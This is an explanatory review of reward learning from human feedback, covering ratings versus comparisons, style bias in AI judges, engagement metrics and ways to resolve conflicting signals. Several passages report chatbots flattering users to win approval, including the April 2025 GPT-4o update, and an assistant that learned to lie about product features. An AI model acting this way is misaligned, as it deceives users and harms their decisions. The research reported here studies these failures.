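This raised the score to 92.7. Another loss, which required a larger gap between the reward model's scores when the preference was stronger, left the result at 91.5. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons weighted by strength worked best, with a score of 93.7.

"HelpSteer2-Preference" concludes that the format of the feedback matters little as long as the training uses all the information in it. This is plausible for clear cases. But before training on the comparisons, the researchers dropped the pairs on which raters disagreed widely and those where the average preference was close to zero, and ratings and comparisons are most likely to conflict on such pairs. The paper's benchmark, RewardBench, also checks only whether the better answer gets the higher score, so it doesn't measure how well a model's scores reflect how good each answer is.

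The model trained on ratings mostly gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant "perfectly helpful", so a developer could use it to discard every answer that scored below 3. The best model trained partly on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7, which were meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A study of paintings gives better evidence on whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The experts also compared 612 pairs of the paintings on each of these five criteria.

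Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Average agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of quality and kind of painting, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

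Rankings from comparisons were still more reliable when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements, so the advantage wasn't only due to the experts having made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings. Greater agreement might not mean greater accuracy, because seeing paintings side by side could draw every expert's attention to the same superficial feature. But in a rough check against high, medium and low groups that experts had settled by discussion, comparisons put paintings in the right order 92% of the time and ratings 86%.

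The researchers could not tell from comparisons alone what a score of 4 looks like, so they used paintings with agreed expert ratings as fixed points. With these fixed points, two ways of converting comparisons into scores gave almost the same results, differing by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without them, the average difference rose to 0.28 points.

Ratings can also show which comparisons are worth making. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, consider how to pick the best few from a large pool, such as job applicants, with a limited number of judgements. Early comparisons may be wasted on ranking the two worst applicants. Their method therefore tends to start with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to get a rough picture, then use comparisons to order the strongest applicants.

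The method uses ratings to choose a shortlist and comparisons to choose the winner, and it assumes that both reflect a single level of quality in each applicant. If people weigh features differently when they rate than when they compare, an applicant whom the comparisons would have favoured may not reach the shortlist.

### When an AI model does the judging

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges instead of people to train and test other models. A judge can score answers one at a time or compare them, and the method makes a difference here too.

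Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether style could mislead four AI judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs of answers, noted which one the judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The rewriting reversed the judges' preferences about 35% of the time when they compared the two answers directly, but only about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately.

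The researchers wrote pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well but differed in style. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the answers, they called a tie at most 7.3% of the time, although ties were allowed. Another test suggests that the scores were not merely insensitive to differences of any kind. When the researchers made some answers break instructions and sound more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two of its three instructions, while the accuracy of the scores hardly changed.

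In other tests, ties are a serious weakness of separate scores. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs in which one answer makes appropriate use of what the AI knows about the user and the other does not. Five AI judges scored the right answer higher in 63.0% of cases, tied the two in 35.9%, and scored the wrong answer higher in only about 1%. When they compared the answers directly, they were right 89.0% of the time and wrong in most or all of the rest. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of the scores to about 81%, still below 89.0%, so the comparisons contained information that the scores lacked.

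A developer who wants few false signals might therefore prefer scores, and one who needs a verdict on every pair might prefer comparisons. When comparing answers, an AI judge may also favour one because it comes first or second. In *PersEvalBench*, judges picked the same answer in both orders 90.5% of the time. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that when four models compared passages for their relevance to a search, swapping the passages changed the verdict in roughly 24% to 45% of cases.

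*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons agree better with human judgements than scores do, but are more affected by length and tone. It also cites evidence that scores are easier to manipulate with text designed to fool the judge. The evidence on length and tone covers both human and AI judges.

Some of the conflict between an AI judge's scores and its comparisons comes from rounding. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the two conflicted in 23% to 37% of pairs for four judges using a five-point scale, where a tie in only the scores or only the comparisons counted as a conflict. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it gives one. Suppose a judge puts 60% on a score of 4 for both answers, but puts the other 40% on 5 for the first answer and on 3 for the second. It gives both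 answers a 4, although the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Using these averages with a 100-point scale reduced conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9% for one judge and from 28.0% to 22.6% for another.

These AI judges are now old. An August 2026 audit, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, included GPT-5.5 and found clear reversals in none of 96 cases in one test and one of 48 in another. It still found large inconsistencies that depended on how the researchers asked, and recommends checking a model's judgements against those of people. Consistent answers from an AI judge can stand in for human ratings only if they also match what the raters want.

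### Asking what a better answer is worth

Since comparisons leave out strength, developers could ask about it directly. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation on teaching robots, observes that each comparison carries little information and proposes scaled comparisons as a richer kind of feedback. Whitfill and Slocum use money. They showed raters two answers and asked what they would be willing to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If a rater would pay w to move from A to B, the loss is

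(r(B) − r(A) − w)².

The reward model now has to learn the size of the improvement as well as its direction. In theory, with enough data, this always identifies the model the developer would like best. But the proof assumes that the sums people state match what the improvements are worth to them, and research on pricing gives many reasons to doubt that.

Some of those reasons apply less here. Unlike long-shot bets, most chatbot answers contain no dollar prize that could inflate the price people put on them. The raters also saw both answers together. Mock jurors had very different ideas of what counted as a large sum, but Whitfill and Slocum adjust for such differences by dividing each rater's sums by their spread. Other problems remain. For example, any figure mentioned in the question can influence the sum people give, and what people say they would pay to save birds depends little on how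 many birds would be saved.

The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, and raters said giving a sum took only about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. The sums seem sensible in the researchers' examples. One rater put a high value (6.34 on the adjusted scale) on replacing an error message with a real answer to a question about data structures. The value was 0.13 when two answers both explained "nuclear family" accurately and one was just more formal and informative.

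A model trained on the stated sums predicted new sums with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This is weak evidence that the sums measure strength of preference better, because the test used the same kind of answer that the first model was trained on.

Another experiment avoids that problem. Raters compared answers to three prompts, stated how much each improvement was worth, and then chose between two whole models. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods favoured different models, the figures were 92% for stated amounts and 33% for comparisons. The stated amounts contained information about the raters' overall choices that the comparisons missed, at least with only three prompts.

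The results from ordinary training were more mixed. Whitfill and Slocum trained language models directly on the feedback, without a separate reward model, and tested them on new pairs of answers. The model trained on sums favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time, and the one trained on comparisons 51.1%. When they gave more weight to pairs with larger stated sums, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Where the answers differed mainly in style, training on comparisons did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. Training on sums seems to have shifted the model's gains towards the improvements that raters said were worth more, as intended, without making it much better overall.

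Nobody paid the stated sums, so Bernheim would give them less authority than real purchases. The same goes for comparisons if the raters never use the answers they pick. A developer could test the sums by giving raters a budget to spend on better answers to their own questions.

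## Do clicks and approvals show what users want?

Paid raters never use the answers they judge, but people who scroll through a social network or ask a chatbot for advice are affected by what they get. Their clicks, replies and return visits are choices they make for themselves, the kind Bernheim thinks deserves deference. Yet many people regret the time they spend on these services. Their survey answers, and their opinions of a chatbot's advice after acting on it, can also conflict with how they behaved at the time.

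### One more potato chip

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a website to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she hopes he will move it out of reach. If she had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably be right.

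In their model, impulses and considered preferences both affect how long a user stays on a website. For each item she looks at, she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. Items are worth v to her on average until she has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to her impulses, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

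On average, she looks at 1/(1 − q) items that she wants and then p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. This gives

average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Her considered preference controls whether she visits at all, so she stays away if the benefit would be negative.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the website picks items that appeal more to impulse.

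| p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stays away | 0 |

A company that sees only how long people stay would think it was improving the site, until the user suddenly quit. Better content can also make visits longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, she again looks at 14 items, but her benefit is 7 instead of 1. The company can't tell from the length of her visits which of these has happened. Even a company that cares only about making its users happy has this problem.

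Items that appeal to impulse aren't always harmful, because they may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user's benefit is then highest when p is about 0.55, where she gets 6.5 from 11 items. Her visits are longest when p is about 0.9, where she looks at nearly 20 items and gets no benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's considered preference is her real one. Choices can still be evidence of that preference in their model, because it determines whether she visits a website. A visit therefore shows that she expects to gain from it overall, so opening the website is better evidence of what she wants than watching one more video.

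### The posts people answer and the posts they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether behaviour and stated preferences diverge on Twitter, now X. Twitter ranked posts by predicting, among other things, whether a user would reply to, repost or linger on them.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

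Overall, people wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political posts less (by 0.18). Those political posts also expressed much more anger (by 0.75), and the algorithm's selection left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. Behaviour therefore seems a reasonable guide to most of what people say they want to see, but a poor guide to the political posts they want.

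Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by how much the person had wanted them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, and fewer of them attacked political opponents. But this was almost entirely because people saw fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer posts by Republicans but about the same proportion of attacks on Republicans. The new ranking also didn't significantly change how people felt about either side.

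This is a reason to doubt that ranking by stated preferences would improve public debate, but it doesn't show that the answers misrepresent what people want. People may sincerely prefer to hear from their own side. They may also have had few alternatives, since the algorithm had picked about half of the 20 posts and polite posts from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

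Different kinds of behaviour can also conflict. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to fit the users' values (average rank correlation 0.30), while posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15), especially for Democrats.

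The table shows how well people's own behaviour fitted their stated values, using the same measure.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they object to it, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Someone who replies to tell a stranger he is wrong may therefore see more posts like the stranger's. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether this weighting causes the mismatch, and their figures for individual behaviour come from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. But following, liking and replying are all choices, and here two of the three agree with what people say about themselves.

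### Approving of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with several other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

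Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it based on the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A thumbs-up is a rating, so this was not a case of choices overruling more accurate ratings. In trials of this kind, OpenAI also looks at side-by-side comparisons, which are choices, and at how people use the model. All of these measure short-term responses. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company judged the update a mistake partly because its guidelines discourage flattery, and it gave no figures on how many users came to agree.

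Experiments give clearer evidence that people can prefer answers that serve them worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

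In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Flattery had even larger effects here, making people feel more right (by 62% and 43%) and less willing to make amends (by 28% and 21%).

People often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest". If they wanted an honest opinion and thought they were getting one, they misunderstood what they were rating, much as Norma misremembered what was in the yellow box. The flattering answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so people rated them without information they might have needed.

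The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask people later whether they regretted following the advice. Some people in the real conflicts may have been in the right, and the flattering version may have served them well.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that might give someone false beliefs, or in which someone left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated, users gave moderate and severe cases of every kind a thumbs-up more often than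 usual.

Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, saying "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." But most people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, for example by confronting supposed conspirators, still held those beliefs. Asking them again would not have corrected their ratings, because they hadn't discovered the mistake.

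### Asking after the outcome

Someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence her guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards chatbots for making people too optimistic. They propose asking for feedback after people have seen the consequences.

The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the assistant can see which televisions have it. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on feedback given at the end of the conversation, and another on feedback given after the customer had decided what to buy and learned whether it met her needs. To avoid exposing people to bad purchases, they used another AI model to simulate the customer and what happened next.

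The simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys, not on what the assistant said about it. If she buys a television without 8K resolution, she will find out however well the assistant described it, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. The version trained on immediate feedback did learn to lie. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants for items that had to meet a given requirement. People rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers also scored each person's result. Buying an unsuitable item scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest was $600 scored 0.75.

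| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first assistant's rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 because of a difference in what people knew. The same people used the same scale both times, so the response mode can't explain the drop. The researchers measured regret by letting buyers choose whether to return the item, and those choices agreed with the later ratings. In this experiment, when people answered and what they knew by then mattered much more than whether they answered with a choice or a rating.

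Shopping is an easy case, because the requirement is clear and the customer soon finds out whether the item meets it. Advice about a marriage or a career may take years to show results, and many other things will affect them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated consequences would need more elaborate simulations. In their experiment with people, participants who bought nothing also received no further information, so anyone the assistant had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. Later judgements can be wrong too, as the colonoscopy patients' memories of their pain show.

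### Who decides which preference is the real one?

Companies that trust surveys over behaviour may cater to what their users aspire to like rather than what they enjoy. Someone who tells a video site she wants documentaries may only wish she watched them, and she may get more out of comedy clips after a long day at work. Milli and colleagues note that economists tend to trust behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do and people may say what they think researchers want to hear. The same doubts apply to the values people reported to Epstein and colleagues.

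There is also a risk of paternalism. If a company can decide which clicks are impulsive, it can ignore any behaviour it disapproves of. Sharma and colleagues similarly think that a chatbot which replaces a person's values with its own may disempower her, however good the intentions behind it. They also suggest that when people give high ratings to conversations in which they hand over decisions, it may be because they really want to defer to the AI. A man who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message to his sister may understand that he is handing over the decision about what to say, and want to do so.

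These objections are weaker when the person corrects her own earlier answer. A shopper who returns a television because its resolution is lower than she wanted isn't describing an ideal self, and nobody is overruling her. The objections are stronger when a company relies on a general survey answer that the person's later experience doesn't confirm.

Companies could instead let people set their own preferences, for example with a button to see less of something. Many sites already do this, but Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people with such controls often still struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted. The researchers also tried changing their own ranking so that, among posts a person wanted equally, it ranked those less hostile to political opponents higher. This greatly reduced the hostility people saw without showing them more posts from their own side. It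 didn't override anyone's stated preferences because it only broke ties.

We can test whether survey answers are idealised by seeing if people keep using a service that follows those answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts, with experience of seven large platforms, agreed that using surveys to rank posts can make users more likely to stay. If users had only been describing their ideal selves, we would expect them to get bored and leave. Some may stay out of habit, but in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the decision to come back reflects a considered preference.

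## Which signal should a reward learner follow when they conflict?

A developer may have comparisons, ratings and records of what users do, but it usually trains an AI system to increase a single reward. When these signals conflict, the developer has to decide what that reward should be.

Suppose people judge two answers to the same question, A and B. In 100 direct comparisons, they pick A 60 times. In 100 other cases they rate the two answers separately, and A gets the higher rating only 30 times. (To keep the arithmetic simple, there are no ties.) The developer could follow any of five rules:

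1. Obey choice, and ignore the ratings. This assumes that choices have an authority or accuracy that ratings lack.
2. Pool everything, treating each response as a noisy choice driven by one reward. This assumes that people judge by the same reward however she asks, and that only random error makes their responses differ.
3. Keep only the rankings that both signals support, and act cautiously elsewhere. This assumes that the signals are right where they agree, and that the system can afford to wait where they don't.
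4. Use whichever signal fits the job. This assumes that she knows what the job is and which way of asking resembles it.
5. Ask people to resolve the conflict. This assumes that they can, and that her question won't push them towards one answer.

### Obeying choice

If the developer follows the choices, she trains the system to prefer A. She would do so even if A had the lower rating in all 100 pairs.

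Research on training gives this rule some support. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, report that most published studies favour comparisons over ratings, and they know of only one that argues the opposite. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes more mixed results. In experiments with Atari games, for example, neither learning from comparisons nor fitting numerical scores consistently produced better play. Even if comparisons clearly worked better, that might show only that they are an efficient way to learn preferences people also express in ratings. It wouldn't show which signal to trust when the two conflict.

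The rule also needs a reason to defer to choices, and Bernheim's reason doesn't cover paid raters, who never use the answers they pick. The developer could avoid this problem by counting only choices that matter to the person choosing. For example, she could show users two answers to their own question and let them continue the conversation from the one they pick. But if users pick flattery, the system will learn to flatter, and she will have discarded the ratings that might have helped her notice.

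### Treating every response as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to treat very different kinds of feedback as choices. Someone who switches off a robot has in effect chosen a robot that stops where it is over one that carries on. Someone who punishes a robot prefers what she expected it to do to what it did. In their model, a person picks option c from a set of options C with probability

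P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. Here r is the reward, and ψ translates each option into the behaviour it stands for, such as stopping or carrying on. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With two answers and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

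The learner combines several kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses, using a separate β for each kind, and choosing the reward that maximizes the product. Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent once the reward is fixed. A rater who is tired all afternoon would break this assumption, because tiredness would affect many of their responses in the same way.

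In the example, each pair of ratings can count as a choice of the higher-rated answer. If β is the same for both signals, A wins 90 of 200 responses, or 45%, so B gets the higher reward. If the developer had collected only 10 pairs of ratings, with A ahead in three, A would win 63 of 110 responses, or 57%, and get the higher reward. People's opinions are the same in both cases, but the winner depends on how many ratings she paid for. At these percentages, B gets the higher reward once there are more than 50 pairs.

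A separate β for each signal gives the more reliable one more weight. Let n be the number of responses of each kind. A then wins if

n(comparisons) × β(comparisons) × 0.10 > n(ratings) × β(ratings) × 0.20,

where 0.10 and 0.20 are the distances of 60% and 30% from an even split. With 100 responses of each kind, β has to be more than twice as high for comparisons as for ratings.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it is worth measuring β for each kind of feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave simulated and real people a known goal, estimated β from how well their feedback fitted it, and used that β to learn other goals. In simulations, this worked much better than the usual default of β = 1 when the feedback was very noisy. In a study with seven people, it helped when they demonstrated a route using slippery controls, but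 made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

Overestimating how reliably people choose, by setting β too high, did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and someone picks B by mistake. At β = 1, the model gives this mistake a 27% chance. At β = 5, it gives it less than 1%, so a learner would treat a single mistake as very strong evidence that B is better. A developer who doesn't know how reliable people are should therefore err toward a low β.

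She could measure β for ratings and comparisons by asking people to judge only factual accuracy, in cases where she knows which answer is more accurate. This would show how well they carry out an assigned task, but it might not show what they pay attention to when they judge by their own standards, which seems to cause preference reversals.

A reward learner can also estimate reliability from the feedback itself. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual workers who compare items, and its method copes well with careless and even hostile workers. A careless worker is easy to spot when most of the others agree, but a learner with only two response modes, such as choices and ratings, has no majority to check them against.

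In the example, no single reward can predict a majority for A in comparisons and a majority for B in ratings, whatever positive values β takes. A learner that chooses β to fit the data as closely as possible treats the comparisons as coin tosses and picks B. With only 10 pairs of ratings, it treats the ratings as coin tosses and picks A. Which option it picks still depends on the amount of data, but the switch now happens at about 25 pairs of ratings instead of 50.

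### Does pooling work in practice?

Real data sometimes support the idea that different signals reflect the same preferences. *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1992) compared people's actual trips to lakes and rivers in Alberta with choices the same people made between imaginary sites. The two sets of choices seemed to reflect different preferences when analysed separately, but similar ones once the analysis allowed one set to be noisier than the other.

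This is good evidence that a difference in noise can look like a difference in taste. But both signals were choices, and noise of this kind can only make a preference look weaker or stronger, not reverse it. *Combining Sources of Preference Data*, a working paper, introduces the idea of testing whether real and hypothetical choices come from the same process. A developer could run a similar test on comparisons and ratings before pooling them.

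Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, using ten simulated environments, mostly with robots that walk, run or swim. A program generated all the feedback from a known reward. It rated and compared stretches of behaviour, demonstrated good behaviour, corrected bad behaviour, scored types of situation and compared those types with each other. The other kinds often worked as well as comparisons of stretches of behaviour, or better. Feedback about types of situation generally worked best, though it would be harder to collect from people.

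The researchers then averaged the reward models trained on the six kinds of feedback. For one running robot, the average did as well as the best single kind. For a walking robot, it did no better than a typical single kind. All the feedback came from the same reward, with only random errors, so we can learn little from these results about conflicts between ratings and choices. But they show that averaging may not help much even under such favourable conditions.

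Fageot and colleagues had more success, also with simulated data. They treat a rating as a comparison between the item and a learned threshold. In one simulation, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and accuracy on the best items mattered most. At the largest budget, the correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 with only ratings or only comparisons, and over 0.9 with a mixture, even when just 10% of the budget went to the less-used kind.

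The threshold lets the model correct for raters who are generous to every item, but not for raters who favour a particular type of answer only when rating. The simulations included no such raters, because the ratings and comparisons came from the same scores.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to combine sources. It proves that two sources together narrow down the possible rewards more than either does alone if each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. Ratings and comparisons may meet this condition, since ratings show whether an answer is good enough and comparisons can separate answers with equal ratings. But the proof assumes that both sources reflect the same reward.

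### More data cures noise but not bias

If people picked at random, A would still win at least 60 of 100 comparisons about 3% of the time. So the majority for A might be a fluke, in which case the comparisons don't really conflict with the ratings. The developer can find out by collecting more comparisons, because chance can't explain A winning 60% of 10,000.

Now suppose each response mode has its own bias, a constant push towards one of the answers. Let d be A's lead in reward, and let b(c) and b(r) be the push towards A in comparisons and in ratings. With β = 1 for both, the percentages imply

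d + b(c) = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

d + b(r) = log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85.

With two equations and three unknowns, there are infinitely many solutions. The table gives three of them, rounded to two decimal places.

| A's lead in reward | Push towards A in comparisons | Push towards A in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 0.41 | −0.85 |
| −0.85 | 1.25 | 0 |

A is better in the top row, the answers are equally good in the middle row, and B is better in the bottom row. All three rows fit the data perfectly. Collecting more responses would give more precise estimates of 0.41 and −0.85, and so of the difference between the two biases, but it would never show which row is true.

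A single β can sometimes make up for part of a bias. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, measuring β helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, though a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better. Measuring β didn't help when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with the wrong model of people may end up with a worse reward than one a designer could have written by hand.

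*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. Favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because someone who pursues a goal skilfully behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets every decision backwards, and the second description is only slightly longer. A learner therefore needs some assumption about people that it can't get from watching them.

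Developers can supply such assumptions. For example, Tripathi and colleagues found that a confident style can sway AI judges when they compare answers. A developer could measure this effect in people and subtract it from the comparisons. If it were the only bias in comparisons, she would know b(c) and could work out d. But subtracting it makes sense only if a confident style shouldn't count in an answer's favour, and some users may like that style. If people form preferences while answering, it is an open question whether any data could distinguish a bias in one response mode from a preference that exists only in that mode.

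### Acting only where the signals agree

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. She may say it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. If a learner is confident in both signals and multiplies the probabilities they give each possible reward, every reward looks very unlikely, because each one contradicts something Alice has said or done. The researchers prefer that the learner keep a range of possible rewards until it has more evidence.

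They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into dough and then bake a cake or make toast. When one signal favours cake and the other favours toast, a cautious robot should make dough, which it needs for both, and then stop. Their main method is to imagine behaviour that mixes the two aims in various proportions and work out which rewards would explain each mixture. They prove a modest guarantee that, whichever signal is wrong, following any of these rewards serves Alice at least as well as following the worse of the two signals.

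The rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, but it counts ratings as evidence as well as choices. In the example, it does not rank A and B. If a third answer loses to both in comparisons and ratings, the developer can train the system to avoid it. She would leave the comparison between A and B out of the training data, or let the system offer users both answers.

This may leave her with too little to learn from. In the human data that Bansal and colleagues collected, both signals favoured the same answer in only about a quarter of pairs. Caution can also make a system useless. Suppose the kitchen robot can turn its flour into pasta instead of dough, and both signals slightly favour pasta. The robot also allows that each signal may be wrong about the food it ranks highest. Pasta might then be what Alice wants most, so the robot keeps the flour and makes nothing.

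Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that every method has to trade caution against usefulness. Their robot can start on a plan that might be wrong, and needs to stop only before a step that would rule out something Alice may want. A chatbot can usually give a second answer if the first doesn't help, so it has less reason to hold back than a robot about to use the last of the flour.

### Fitting the signal to the job

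A developer can apply Bernheim's test of matching purposes to each use of a reward model. Fageot and colleagues recommend comparisons for telling the best items apart, and ratings for judging many items quickly or deciding which ones pass a threshold. The developer would therefore use the comparisons to choose between two drafts, which would favour A, and the ratings to discard poor answers, which would give B the better chance of passing.

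She could also use both, as Zhao and colleagues did with paintings, with comparisons setting the order and ratings setting the scale. When the two disagree about the order, this mostly means following the choices.

The same job can suit either signal. A chatbot may have to pick one answer from several candidates, which is like a comparison. But the user sees only the answer it picks, which is more like a separate rating. Hsee's music dictionaries show that people can favour one option when they see both and the other when they judge each alone. A developer who already favours one signal could describe the job to suit that signal.

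The designer of a reward learner can decide how to measure success before she sees the signals conflict. For a shopping assistant, she might check whether customers' purchases met their needs, then follow whichever signal better predicts that. Without such a measure, she has to use her own judgement to choose a signal. If she chooses wrongly, the mistake can spread when colleagues reuse the reward model for another task.

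### Asking people to resolve it

In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest one, but she has usually taken cheap ones. Her options are a nine-hour flight for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. The assistant would book the one-hour flight if it followed her words and the nine-hour flight if it followed her past choices. Averaging the rewards it learned from each would make it book the five-hour flight, which neither signal favours. The researchers suggest that it ask her first.

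Jeon and colleagues give a rule for choosing what to ask. The learner calculates how much each kind of question would reduce its uncertainty about the reward on average, and accounts for how much of the person's time the question would take. Suppose the wrong flight would cost Alice $40 in lost time or money, and the assistant assigns two flights equal chances of being the right one. Guessing would cost her $20 on average, so a question that takes a dollar's worth of her time is well worth asking. A question that takes the same amount of time is probably not worth asking about the wording of a chatbot's answer.

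The developer with answers A and B can ask people to resolve the conflict only if the same people gave both kinds of feedback. If one group compared the answers and another rated them, it may be that no individual gave conflicting responses. If the same 100 people did both, between 30 and 90 of them contradicted themselves.

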